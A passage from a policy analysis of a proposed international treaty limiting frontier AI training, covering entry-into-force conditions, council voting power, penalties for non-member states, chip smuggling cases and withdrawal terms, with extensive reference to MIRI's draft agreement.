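3. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have ratified, and Taiwan has accepted inspections as a separate customs territory.

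A fixed table of each state's chips would stop governments from arguing about smuggled chips every time someone ratified. The Montreal Protocol did something similar by using consumption in a past year. The table should also count chips by location rather than ownership, because inspectors need the host state's permission to enter.

The share rule is a poor way to ensure that China joins, because the United States has about 72 per cent of the compute, China about 10 and everyone else about 18.

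| Share required | Could the United States meet it alone? | Could the rest meet it without China? | What the two would need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, as at Montreal | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 80 per cent | No | Yes | Nothing |
| 85 per cent | No | Yes | 3 of their 18 points |
| 95 per cent | No | No | 13 of their 18 points |

China would be indispensable only if the required share were above 90 per cent, and at 95 per cent a few other hosts with just over 5 per cent between them could block the agreement. It is better to name China as a required party and keep the required share at 85 per cent. The other states, which together hold 18 per cent, would then have to withhold more than 15 percentage points to block the agreement, which none of them could do alone.

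The clause makes six governments indispensable: those of the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It does not require France, Russia, Israel or Kenya, because their shares are too small.

Each of the six would like to ratify last, as Russia did with Kyoto. If only South Korea were missing, its government could ask for a permanent council seat or a higher ceiling for Korean developers, and the others might well agree rather than start again. If Japan did the same, the two would wait for each other. China could also stall by objecting to the form of Taiwan's acceptance and then blaming Taiwan for the delay.

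The length of the agreement makes this worse. In Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states that care more about the future can enforce a deal more easily, but they also have more reason to bargain hard over its terms and to delay. MIRI's halt might last for decades, and a state that accepted bad terms could be stuck with them that long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that under most proposals for limiting AI development, the agreement would eventually end. Even a fixed date for reviewing seats and payments, perhaps after five years, would give states less reason to fight over each concession. The ceiling should stay in force during the review.

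### A second attempt

The clause should name a state only if its absence could do serious damage before the others had time to bring it in. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need years to do such damage. Taiwan would need only months, but it is the hardest of all to name. The clause can get round this by requiring a fact instead of a signature:

1. The United States and China have ratified.
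2. The states that have ratified host at least 85 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to the fixed table.
3. Two of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have ratified.
4. Inspectors have begun to count chips at plants that package at least 90 per cent of the world's AI processors.
5. If the second, third or fourth condition is still unmet after a year, two-thirds of the states that have ratified, including the United States and China, may waive it.

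Taiwan's authorities could meet the fourth condition through a technical arrangement with the inspectors, without signing the treaty. They and Beijing could still delay the treaty's entry into force, but for a year at most. The same limit would apply to two suppliers that held out together. The test ban has no such waiver. Its members can hold conferences to encourage ratification, but cannot change the list by majority vote.

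The clause cannot stop the United States or China from holding out, because a limit without either would achieve little. It also leaves a gap for countries that host chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could stay out and rent out chips for a forbidden training run within days. American ratification would narrow that gap, since American companies own many of the chips abroad and would have to obey American law, but it would not cover chips that local companies own.

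### Applying the rules before they bind

Even with a well-designed entry-into-force clause, a treaty takes time to bind. The NPT took 20 months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a given amount of compute can do after 20 months what would have taken about six times as much at the start. Developers who knew a ceiling was coming would also rush to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

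States can apply a treaty provisionally, which means following it before it formally takes effect. International law allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally after joining it in September 2013. Inspectors reached Damascus nearly two weeks before the convention took effect for Syria, though Syria's declaration of its weapons later proved incomplete.

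An AI agreement could apply the ceiling and the duty to declare chips from the day of signature, with inspections wherever the host agreed. A holdout would then lose most of its leverage, because its delay would no longer leave the others unprotected. The test ban's negotiators could likewise have let on-site inspections begin at signature, at least among willing states.

Provisional rules are weaker than they look because a government can usually end them by announcing that it won't ratify. An American president could order some steps alone, but a lasting limit on private companies would probably need Congress. Governments may also settle for provisional rules and put off ratifying. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Members of an AI agreement could encourage ratification by reserving some benefits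 for full parties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several benefits that researchers have proposed, including a joint laboratory that pools talent and computing power.

### More members or stricter rules

Negotiators can often gain members by asking less of them. In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) argues that countries will often do better with a treaty that all of them join than with a strict one that attracts only a few, though this result requires him to relax his usual assumption about rational behaviour slightly.

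In the earlier example, if all 20 states made a fifth of the full effort, each would give up 0.7 and receive 4. The total gain would be 66, the same as when four states made the full effort and 16 made none. A broad treaty is therefore better than the four-state one if it gets more than a fifth of the full effort from every state. States would also have less reason to leave. At a fifth of the full effort, a state would gain 0.5 by leaving, compared with 2.5 if all 20 were making the full effort, so the others would need a smaller penalty to keep it in.

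A threshold based only on the number of ratifications works for harms that shrink gradually as more states act. If 150 governments required basic testing and shared incident reports, they would probably prevent more fraud and hacking than ten governments with excellent laws. Those rules could take effect after any 40 states ratify, without requiring any particular state to be among them.

A ceiling that protects against superintelligence is harder to relax safely. If members raised it tenfold to win over a reluctant state, they might permit the system they meant to prevent, and the extra member would not make up for that. For that risk, a strict ceiling has to take priority over wider membership, and the rules should depend on as few states joining as the danger allows.

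Negotiators can still seek agreement on part of an issue. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree on a complete nuclear test ban, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but all three continued to develop weapons through underground tests. A ban on only the largest AI training runs might be as easy to start, but developers would then put their effort into what it left out, such as better algorithms or many smaller runs.

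## Who votes, who can block and who only attends

Once an agreement is in force, somebody has to adjust the ceiling as algorithms improve, send out inspectors and pay for them. MIRI's November 2025 draft is the most detailed text on who would do this. It would have the United States and China decide nearly everything, at least at first.

### The limits and who applies them

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large modifications of open-weight models. Mistral, for example, could keep adapting Large 4 with up to about 330 billion tokens per run.

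The middle band would affect many more countries than the ban. Training a two-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. To do this, a Kenyan company would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the data centre, and either could refuse. Kenya's government would have no vote. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology, which might cover some of the projects Kenya cares about most.

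A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day. It would track chips, test models and keep the list of approved methods. Its director-general could change the ceiling immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

The Executive Council would appoint the director-general, adopt the budget, set policy and approve surprise inspections. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

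### What a later member could decide

Suppose France joined two years after the agreement took effect. None of the draft's 15 articles is devoted to how a state joins, and none sets out a procedure for admitting a party to the council. But changes to the governance structure need an amendment, and amendments need the council's consensus. The United States and China would therefore both have to agree to a French seat. Without one, France would have these rights:

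| Subject | What France could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits and amendments | Recommend a change | Vote on a change or block one |
| Surprise inspections | Request one in another country; reject individual inspectors sent to France | Approve an inspection, or stop one in France |
| Banned research | Send a representative to the division that defines it | Override a council member's veto |
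| Suspected cheating | Ask another party for an explanation, due within five days | Rule on whether that party broke the agreement |
| Council meetings | Speak and see relevant secrets, if the council invites it | Attend uninvited, or vote |
| Budget | Leave the regular costs to the council's members | Decide how the money is spent |
| Withdrawal | Leave after 12 months' notice | Keep its large chip clusters or its equipment for making advanced chips |

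France could also attend a review conference every three years, but the council alone would decide whether to change anything afterwards.

The amendment rule is the harshest part. Under ordinary treaty law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. In the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. France could join and face heavier duties a year later. If it objected, its only option would be to withdraw and lose the chips it needs to run existing AI services.

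The inspection rule also favors the United States and China. Since a surprise inspection needs consensus, either country could block one at its own sites, but no other party could. The two would partly make up for these vetoes by watching each other with their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned, a right France would not have.

### Why the council is so small

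Scher and colleagues keep the council small for the sake of speed, though they expect to add a few influential states and leave the choice to negotiations. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, however, describes a council that consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China.

The consensus rule would give every new council member a veto, which would make the two founders more likely to keep other states out, even those whose advice they valued.

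However, a council of two is quick only when its members get along. The US-China incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Giving more states a veto would not have sped this up, since those two governments would still have had to agree.

The main objection to a two-member council is that two governments would rule everyone else. Developing countries raised a similar complaint when 12 states negotiated the IAEA's statute in 1956. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the agency's board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). China might find the objection awkward, because a two-member council would be more exclusive than the San Francisco Declaration's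 group. When asked about that declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reports.

MIRI could reply that states would join voluntarily, knowing the rules. This is a fair defence of the original ceiling but a weaker defence of the amendment rule, because accepting today's limits does not mean accepting whatever the council adopts later. Joining would also not be entirely voluntary, since members would refuse to sell AI chips to states that stayed out.

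*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by people at MIRI, proposes a council of 15 members. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other ten seats would go to states elected by region. Each council member would have one vote and no veto, and a simple majority would settle most questions. All parties to the treaty would meet at least once a year to elect council members, set policy and adopt the budget.

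Under that design, eight states could change the training ceiling even if the United States and China both opposed the change. If only ten members attended, six votes would be enough. Neither the US Senate nor the Chinese leadership seems likely to accept this. But other governments may find the bilateral draft just as hard to accept, so a workable council would probably fall between the two designs.

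### Four ways to allot seats

#### Technical standing and region

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten states it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in each region not represented among those ten. This usually makes 13 members. The agency's full membership elects the other 22 by region to two-year terms. Under the IAEA's statute, each board member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but setting the size of the budget requires two-thirds.

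Governments argued for years over who deserved a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The American draft of 1955 had 16 seats, and the 12 negotiating states raised this to 23. Belgium, then a major source of uranium, argued that there would be no agency without the producers. The Netherlands could now make a similar case because it is home to ASML, the chip-equipment maker. Uranium producers did receive reserved seats, but an amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished them. A seat given to a state because it controls a supply bottleneck should likewise end when the bottleneck does.

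Technical standing is also less objective than it sounds. In 1956 Egypt wanted states that claimed to be advanced to prove it. In 1977 the board designated Egypt as Africa's most advanced state instead of South Africa, mainly because of apartheid.

The regional rule can keep a state off the board altogether. Mayhew reports that in September 2026, 12 IAEA members belonged to no regional group and were therefore ineligible. Israel is very probably one of them, since its neighbours have kept it out of the Middle East and South Asia group. France was on the 2025–26 board but Israel and Kenya were not, according to Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025). Russia normally receives a designated seat, and Kenya held an elected one from 2022 to 2024.

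#### Region and industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Western Europe and its allies ten, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. Within the regions, 16 seats go to states with especially large chemical industries. Substantive decisions need 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's members.

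France can count on one of the industry seats. Russia has to be elected, and it failed to win election in 2023. Kenya can compete for an African seat. Israel cannot hold a seat until it ratifies the convention.

#### Activity

Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, the 12 original signatories have a permanent right to take part in decisions. A state that joins later has this right, known as consultative status, only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Of the nearly 60 parties, 29 have consultative status and decide by consensus, so each has a veto. The other parties may attend and speak. France and Russia are original signatories, and neither Israel nor Kenya has joined.

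Doing research in Antarctica does not guarantee a state a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, because the existing voting members must also agree that it qualifies. In 2024 they could not agree on Canada or Belarus.

If applied carelessly to AI, this formula would reward states for building what the agreement is meant to limit. A government might fund a large model just to qualify for the council. It would be safer to count contributions to verification, such as inspectors, chip tracking or laboratories that test models. The Netherlands could then earn a vote by opening ASML's sales records, and Kenya by running an evaluation centre.

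#### Fixed privilege

A UN Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent seats have been the same since 1945, although the government in Beijing took over China's in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet Union's in 1991. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones, would have to ratify an amendment to change them, so France and Russia would keep their vetoes even if their power declined. Non-permanent members serve two-year terms. Kenya has served several, and Israel has never served.

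If negotiators copied each formula for an AI council, the four states would probably fare as follows.

| Formula | France | Russia | Israel | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standing and region | Designated, because of Mistral | Designated, at least as the leader in Eastern Europe | No seat unless a region accepted it | Elected from time to time |
| Region and industry | Seat for a leading industry | Would have to win an election | Would have to ratify, then compete with larger countries | One of Africa's seats, in turn |
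| Activity | Vote and veto | Vote and veto, if Sber's models counted | Both, if it built its planned computing centres | Neither, unless testing and inspection counted |
| Fixed privilege | Permanent seat and veto | Permanent seat and veto | Elected at best | Elected at best |

France does well under every formula, so it has little reason to insist on a particular one. Russia has much more at stake, because it could get a veto or no seat at all. The formula that mixes region and industry suits an AI agreement best, since it reflects technical weight without giving any state a veto. Negotiators should add a few seats open to candidates from any region, so that a state's neighbours cannot shut it out. They would still have to give the United States and China some special protection, or neither would join.

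### A council of seven

In a hypothetical council of seven, only the United States and China have vetoes. A decision needs votes from both countries and at least three of the other five members.

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive. The first step is to list every combination of yes votes that would pass a decision. Here, each combination must include both veto holders and at least three of the other five members. There are ten ways to choose three of those five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, which makes 16 winning combinations.

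A member is decisive in a combination if the decision would fail without its vote. Each veto holder is decisive in all 16 combinations. Each of the other five members is decisive only when exactly three of the five vote yes and it is one of them, which happens in six combinations. The total for all seven members is 62 (2 × 16 + 5 × 6). Each veto holder therefore has about 26 per cent of the voting power (16 ÷ 62), and each of the others has about 10 per cent (6 ÷ 62).

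The same method works for other voting rules. The last column of the table below shows how often a proposal would pass if each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting it.

| Rule | United States and China, each | Other five, each | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States and China vote | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| Both, plus three of the other five | 26% | 10% | 80% |
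| All seven must agree | 14% | 14% | 48% |
| Any four of the seven | 14% | 14% | Over 99% |

The first two rows weaken MIRI's argument for a very small council. Giving five more states a vote would block about one proposal in a hundred, but giving them vetoes would block a third. The drafters could therefore admit more states without making the council much slower if they dropped the rule that every member must agree.

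The five would still gain protection, because any three of them could block a decision that the United States and China both wanted. They would also be better off than the elected members of the Security Council, where, by the same calculation, a permanent member has about 17 per cent of the power and an elected member less than 2 per cent, a ratio of ten to one. In the council of seven, the ratio is less than three to one.

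Unanimity is less fair than the seven members' equal shares of power suggest. The United States and China can still block any decision, and now the other five members can too. The index measures how power is divided, so a member's share can grow even as the council becomes unable to act.

It also treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real governments don't vote that way. If three of the five always voted with the United States, the other two would never be decisive. The United States and China would both have to accept the list of members, and China would surely reject one that included three close American allies.

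### Different voters for different decisions

One voting rule cannot suit every decision. A mistaken pause in training can cost companies a great deal of money, but members can reverse it. They may be unable to undo the effects of a limit that was too high. The voting rules should therefore make it easier to tighten the limit than to loosen it.

In the MIRI draft, an emergency reduction ends after 30 days unless every council member approves it. One government could therefore restore the old ceiling by withholding its approval, much as a single Russian vote ended the panel on North Korea. It would be safer to keep the reduction in force for six months unless four of the seven members voted to lift it, with no vetoes. The six-month limit would reassure the United States and China that a director-general could not hold back their companies indefinitely.

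The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent for regular reductions. If its parties cannot reach consensus, they can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party without further ratification, but an amendment that adds a new chemical binds only the states that ratify it. An AI agreement could similarly let a vote lower existing limits for every party, while new kinds of duties would bind only the states that accept them. France, for example, would have to accept a lower training ceiling after a vote, but not a new research ban it had never agreed to. Researchers whose work was banned elsewhere could then move to France, however, so the most important research rules should be in the original text.

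| Decision | Who would decide | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency reduction | The director-general, at once | It stays in force for six months unless four of seven vote to lift it |
| Regular reduction | The United States, China and three of the other five | A reduction fixed in the treaty applies anyway |
| Higher ceiling | The United States, China and four of the other five | The ceiling stays where it is |
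| Surprise inspection | Any party may request one | It goes ahead unless a large majority stops it |
| Budget | Two-thirds of the parties that pay | Last year's budget continues |
| New party | No vote; any state that accepts the duties and inspections may join | Does not apply |
| New council member | The United States, China and three of the other five | The council keeps its present members |
| New kind of duty | The council proposes it and each party decides for itself | It binds only the parties that accept it |

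Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council can stop a surprise inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If an AI agreement copied this rule, the United States and China could not vote to block inspections of themselves. They might resist the rule for that reason, but each would gain the same access to the other.

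States should be able to join without anyone's approval, because each one that joins opens its data centres to inspectors. If existing members could vote on applicants, Arab states might try to keep Israel out and then object that its data centres were not being inspected.

Negotiators should let a vote decide changes to council seats, without requiring ratification. An amendment to the IAEA's statute needs two-thirds of the votes at its General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The conference approved an amendment to enlarge the board in 1999, but according to Mayhew, it has still not entered into force. An AI council could become outdated much faster than a nuclear one. At each five-yearly review of seats, the council could vote to admit a new chipmaking country and drop one that no longer mattered.

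The remaining parties would only attend. The UN Charter lets a state outside the Security Council join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that state's interests specially affected. In an AI agreement, an affected state should be able to claim this right itself, without waiting for an invitation. In an emergency, the director-general could act first and hear that state within a week.

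## What members do about states that stay outside

Voting rules cover only the states that have joined. A state that stays out of an agreement to limit AI training can still weaken it in at least five ways:

- It can train forbidden models itself.
- Companies from member states can move banned research there.
- Researchers who dislike the rules at home can emigrate there.
- It can rent its chips to customers who want to avoid inspectors.
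- Its companies can sell AI services more cheaply because they pay for no inspections.

Cheaper services from states outside an agreement could break it up from the inside. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies that lose customers to these services to lobby their own governments against joining. Companies in the outside states would also lobby against joining, since they would keep the profits from a more powerful model while the whole world would share the harm if it went wrong.

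Under MIRI's draft agreement, members receive benefits and outsiders face penalties that can escalate to military force. France, Russia, Israel and Kenya would respond very differently.

### Supervised computing for members

Under the draft, only members may own or run large numbers of AI chips, and only under supervision. The MIRI team would also give members access to shared computing centres and have richer members pay part of poorer members' costs. But none of the draft's 15 articles guarantees new members any computing time or money, so they would have to rely on the founders' generosity.

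The offer would appeal most to Kenya, which has almost no AI chips to lose. France would gain little, because it has its own chips and Mistral would have to stop training models of its current size. Israel can already buy American chips without accepting a ceiling, so the offer would matter to Israel only if Washington made membership a condition of sale.

Russia cannot legally buy the chips unless the United States and its allies relax their Ukraine sanctions. They could instead let Russian universities use monitored chips in another country. This would cost little, and members could end this access in a day if Russia broke the rules.

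### No chips for outsiders

Members would refuse almost every sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to an outsider. Even a member could buy the equipment only if the whole executive council agreed. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones long after its owner has left the agreement.

The draft covers far more than AI chips. Members would need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one. Manufacturers introduced that process around 2011, and such chips are now in phones, cars and internet routers. If Kenya stayed out, companies there might have to wait for permission to import ordinary electronics parts. This would improve security very little, if at all, and would give other African governments a new reason to stay out.

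Some chips would also get past such a broad ban. Ordinary microcontrollers, the simple chips that run machines, still turn up in Russian cruise missiles despite the sanctions, according to Fortune (2026). AI chips are easier to control because they are expensive and few companies make them. A ban on AI chips alone could work better against Russia than today's sanctions, if China enforced it.

Israel depends on American chip companies and Taiwanese factories, so a ban would hurt it quickly. But the draft also prohibits research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Nvidia's and Amazon's design teams in Israel would therefore lose much of their work whether or not Israel joined, which weakens its incentive to join.

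France would be the hardest state to cut off from chips. If Germany and the Netherlands joined the agreement and France did not, they would have to stop chips from reaching France across open borders. European Union law allows trade restrictions for public security, but enforcing them would take customs checks that the single market abolished. Either the EU's members would have to join together, or the agreement's other members would have to assume that France could obtain any chip sold in the EU.

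Outsiders could still rent chips inside member states. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could cut off this access too, and even access to existing models. Cutting off most outsiders would be a mistake. Inspectors can easily watch a French company that rents monitored chips in Sweden, but if the company could not rent chips, it would have a reason to smuggle them.

### Rules that follow people abroad

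Members would have to keep their companies and residents from funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting banned research. The rule would apply even if a project were split between countries, for example if a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

This should work fairly well against companies, because most have offices and bank accounts in member states. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents, including those working in China, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and several equipment suppliers withdrew American staff within days. Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in California and Tel Aviv, would similarly have to end any banned work in Israel even if Israel stayed out.

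Individual researchers are harder to stop. The MIRI team wants researchers to risk arrest if they move to a non-member state to continue banned work. But France does not extradite its own citizens to countries outside the EU, and Russia does not extradite its citizens at all. If France stayed outside the agreement, a French engineer who left California for Paris would be safe from arrest as long as she did not travel to member states.

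Members could also pay AI researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite a centre, set up in 1994, that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Offering each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, which the United States and China could afford. Some researchers would refuse, though, because they believe in what they are building.

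The greater harm would be to science. Governments would have to decide which papers and university courses count as assistance. American courts have never settled whether the government may forbid people to publish nuclear secrets they worked out themselves, and a ban on AI papers would raise the same question.

### Sanctions, then force

If an outsider kept working towards superintelligence, members could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. The MIRI team would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, which would protect members' companies from cheaper competitors. An import ban would hurt Mistral, but it could not stop people in member states from downloading the company's open-weight models.

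Germany could not impose trade sanctions on France without breaking up the single market. Western countries have already imposed most of the sanctions on Russia that they can bear, so further pressure would have to come from China, which accounts for about a third of Russia's trade. The United States could do Israel great harm but has rarely been willing to. Kenya would be the easiest to punish, but members would gain almost nothing from it.

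The draft allows a member, as a last resort, to sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The member would need credible evidence and would have to explain its reasons publicly. Its action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and to stop once the danger had passed. The member could act without asking the executive council, which would review the action afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

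Kenya is the only one of the four states without nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it is the least likely to build anything members would want to bomb. If the United States attacked a data centre in France, it would also be attacking a country it has promised to defend. Members could still use cyberattacks against a nuclear-armed state.

### Whether the chip supply chain is enough

The MIRI team argues that partial membership is enough if it covers the chip supply chain. It says that no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all joined. That is probably right for at least several years, because an outsider would need its own equivalents of ASML, TSMC and the Korean memory makers. But an outsider may not need to make chips if it can buy them illegally or train a dangerous model with the ones it already has.

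Smuggling is the more immediate problem. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, a broker, has pleaded guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Super Micro Contractor Pleads Guilty In $2.5 Billion AI Chip Diversion Case*. The indictment alleges that in December 2025 he set up dummy servers to show an American inspector, after the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors can miss such a swap if they only count boxes, so they would also need to check serial numbers and see the machines running.

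Another alleged scheme ran through Malaysia and Singapore, where American exporters needed no licence for this hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, a conspirator emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had been shipped to China. The United States seems to be closing this gap. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) says the Commerce Department will require licences for advanced chips going to five countries.

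Chips also leak to China through routes outside Southeast Asia. Taiwan recently indicted nine people over exports of newer Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, and C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, lists Chinese universities among the routes still in use. Fortune reports that Applied Materials, a large American manufacturer, received a $252 million penalty in February for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary.

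Nobody knows how many diverted chips go undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of them, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The median estimate for chips diverted to China is 660,000 H100 equivalents. A state outside the agreement that obtained only 1.5 per cent of that amount would have about 10,000.

That comparison probably makes smuggling look easier than it would be under an agreement. China has many rich buyers, and Epoch AI notes that selling the banned chips is legal there. If China joined, it would have to close that market, and Malaysian and American customs would be looking for the same chips. Smugglers would still find outsiders willing to pay, but they would have fewer sellers and fewer safe routes.

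China's own chip production is a good reason to insist that China join. A coalition that controlled every supplier outside China could slow China down but not stop it. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but that could still be a large number of chips. If Nvidia made ten million H100 equivalents in a year, 4 per cent would be 400,000, which could match the largest training run of 2025 in about five weeks.

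The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling, though the MIRI team points out that an outsider's chips would gradually wear out. The table covers an outsider with 10,000 H100-class chips and no way to get more. Today, that outsider would need about four years to match the largest training run of 2025. The last column shows how long it would have to wait before it could match that run's abilities within a year.

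| Computing needed for the same ability | Chips lost each year | Yearly change in what the remaining chips can do | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third each year | 10% | 2.7 times as much | 1.4 years |
| Falls to a third each year | 50% | 1.5 times as much | 3.4 years |
| Falls by a sixth each year | 10% | 8% more | 18 years |
| Falls by a sixth each year | 20% | 4% less | It never could |

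The wear on an outsider's chips hardly matters if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. The threefold estimate dates from 2024 and reflects the work of thousands of people with large computers for experiments. A small state working alone would probably improve its algorithms much more slowly, which is why the MIRI team expects such a state to need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. But it would need few experiments of its own if researchers elsewhere kept publishing.

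Partial membership is therefore enough for a few years against a state with few chips, provided China is a member. After that, whether it is enough depends more on whether members can hold back research than on how well they control chips. Members would have to bring France and other states with good researchers into the agreement during those first few years.

### How the Montreal Protocol ran out of outsiders

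Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing ozone-destroying CFCs from non-members in 1990. In 1993 they stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and banned imports from them of listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosol cans. They also considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards, but dropped the idea because customs officers could not have told which goods to stop.

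The threat to ban trade with outsiders was credible because members would lose little by carrying it out. By 1990 members included the United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union, which together made most of the world's CFCs. Their companies could take over the sales that outsiders lost, and some were already developing substitutes. Members also had a reason to keep the bans even if nobody else joined, because without the bans CFC factories could have moved to outside countries and sold their products back to members.

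South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the rules to protect its exports. The protocol also let members trade with an outsider if they agreed it was fully complying, so a state could avoid the trade bans without joining. Membership became universal in September 2009, when East Timor ratified. The trade bans probably mattered most to exporters like South Korea, and the fund mattered more to China and India.

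An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for states that comply without joining. Members could then sell chips to Taiwan or Israel if either accepted the ceiling and inspections without signing. Members should also keep their trade ban about as narrow as the protocol's, which covered CFCs and a short list of products but not trade in general.

Members might find a chip ban harder to keep, though. Chip companies can now sell everything they make, but a ceiling on training would reduce demand from their best customers, leaving the companies with spare chips and a strong reason to press for exceptions. Smugglers also exploited the CFC controls, bringing thousands of tonnes a year into the United States in the mid-1990s, and a limit on AI training could tolerate far less leakage.

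### North Korea and the year's notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. They found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it declared. When they asked in early 1993 to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice. It suspended this decision one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors.

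That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea said it was leaving the NPT immediately, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. NPT members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a weapon in October 2006. The Council tightened them severely in 2016 and 2017, and North Korea's recorded exports fell by about 90 per cent, but outside experts estimate that the country now has around 50 warheads.

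The sanctions failed partly because China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner, feared the country's collapse more than its weapons. Military force looked even worse, because American officials who considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994 expected a war that would devastate Seoul.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI call North Korea a good example of how to treat a state that pursues dangerous technology, though they acknowledge that the penalties did not stop it from building nuclear weapons. The example makes more sense as a warning to other states, which can see how poor and isolated North Korea became.

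A state outside an AI agreement would depend more on members than North Korea did. North Korea had its own uranium and based its reactor on a 1950s British design, while no country can train a frontier model without chips from a supply chain that members would control. But a state that left the agreement might already have those chips, just as North Korea already had its reactor when it left the NPT.

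The draft tries to prevent this. A state may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or move them abroad to a place the council approves. After it left, members could still use force against it if they found evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

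A departing state could do a large training run if it left its chips running for a year. The 13,800 chips that Mistral borrowed money to buy, for example, could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, close to the largest training run of 2025. Members should therefore require a departing state to switch off its chips within days, with inspectors present, and use the rest of the year to remove them.

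A government that wanted to race would probably not cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest ways to manage without its help. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. New chips could be designed to need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or members could keep important data centres in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. Work they cite suggests it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that a determined government could not easily defeat.

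The terms could also discourage states from joining. France would lose all its chips if it joined and later left, whereas if it never joined it would keep them, though it might struggle to replace them. Kenya would risk nothing, and Russia and Israel would risk fairly little for now. The clause is hardly believable for the United States, which would have to destroy the chips that provide 72 per cent of the world's AI compute if it left, or send them somewhere China approved.

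### Whether members may do this to states that never agreed

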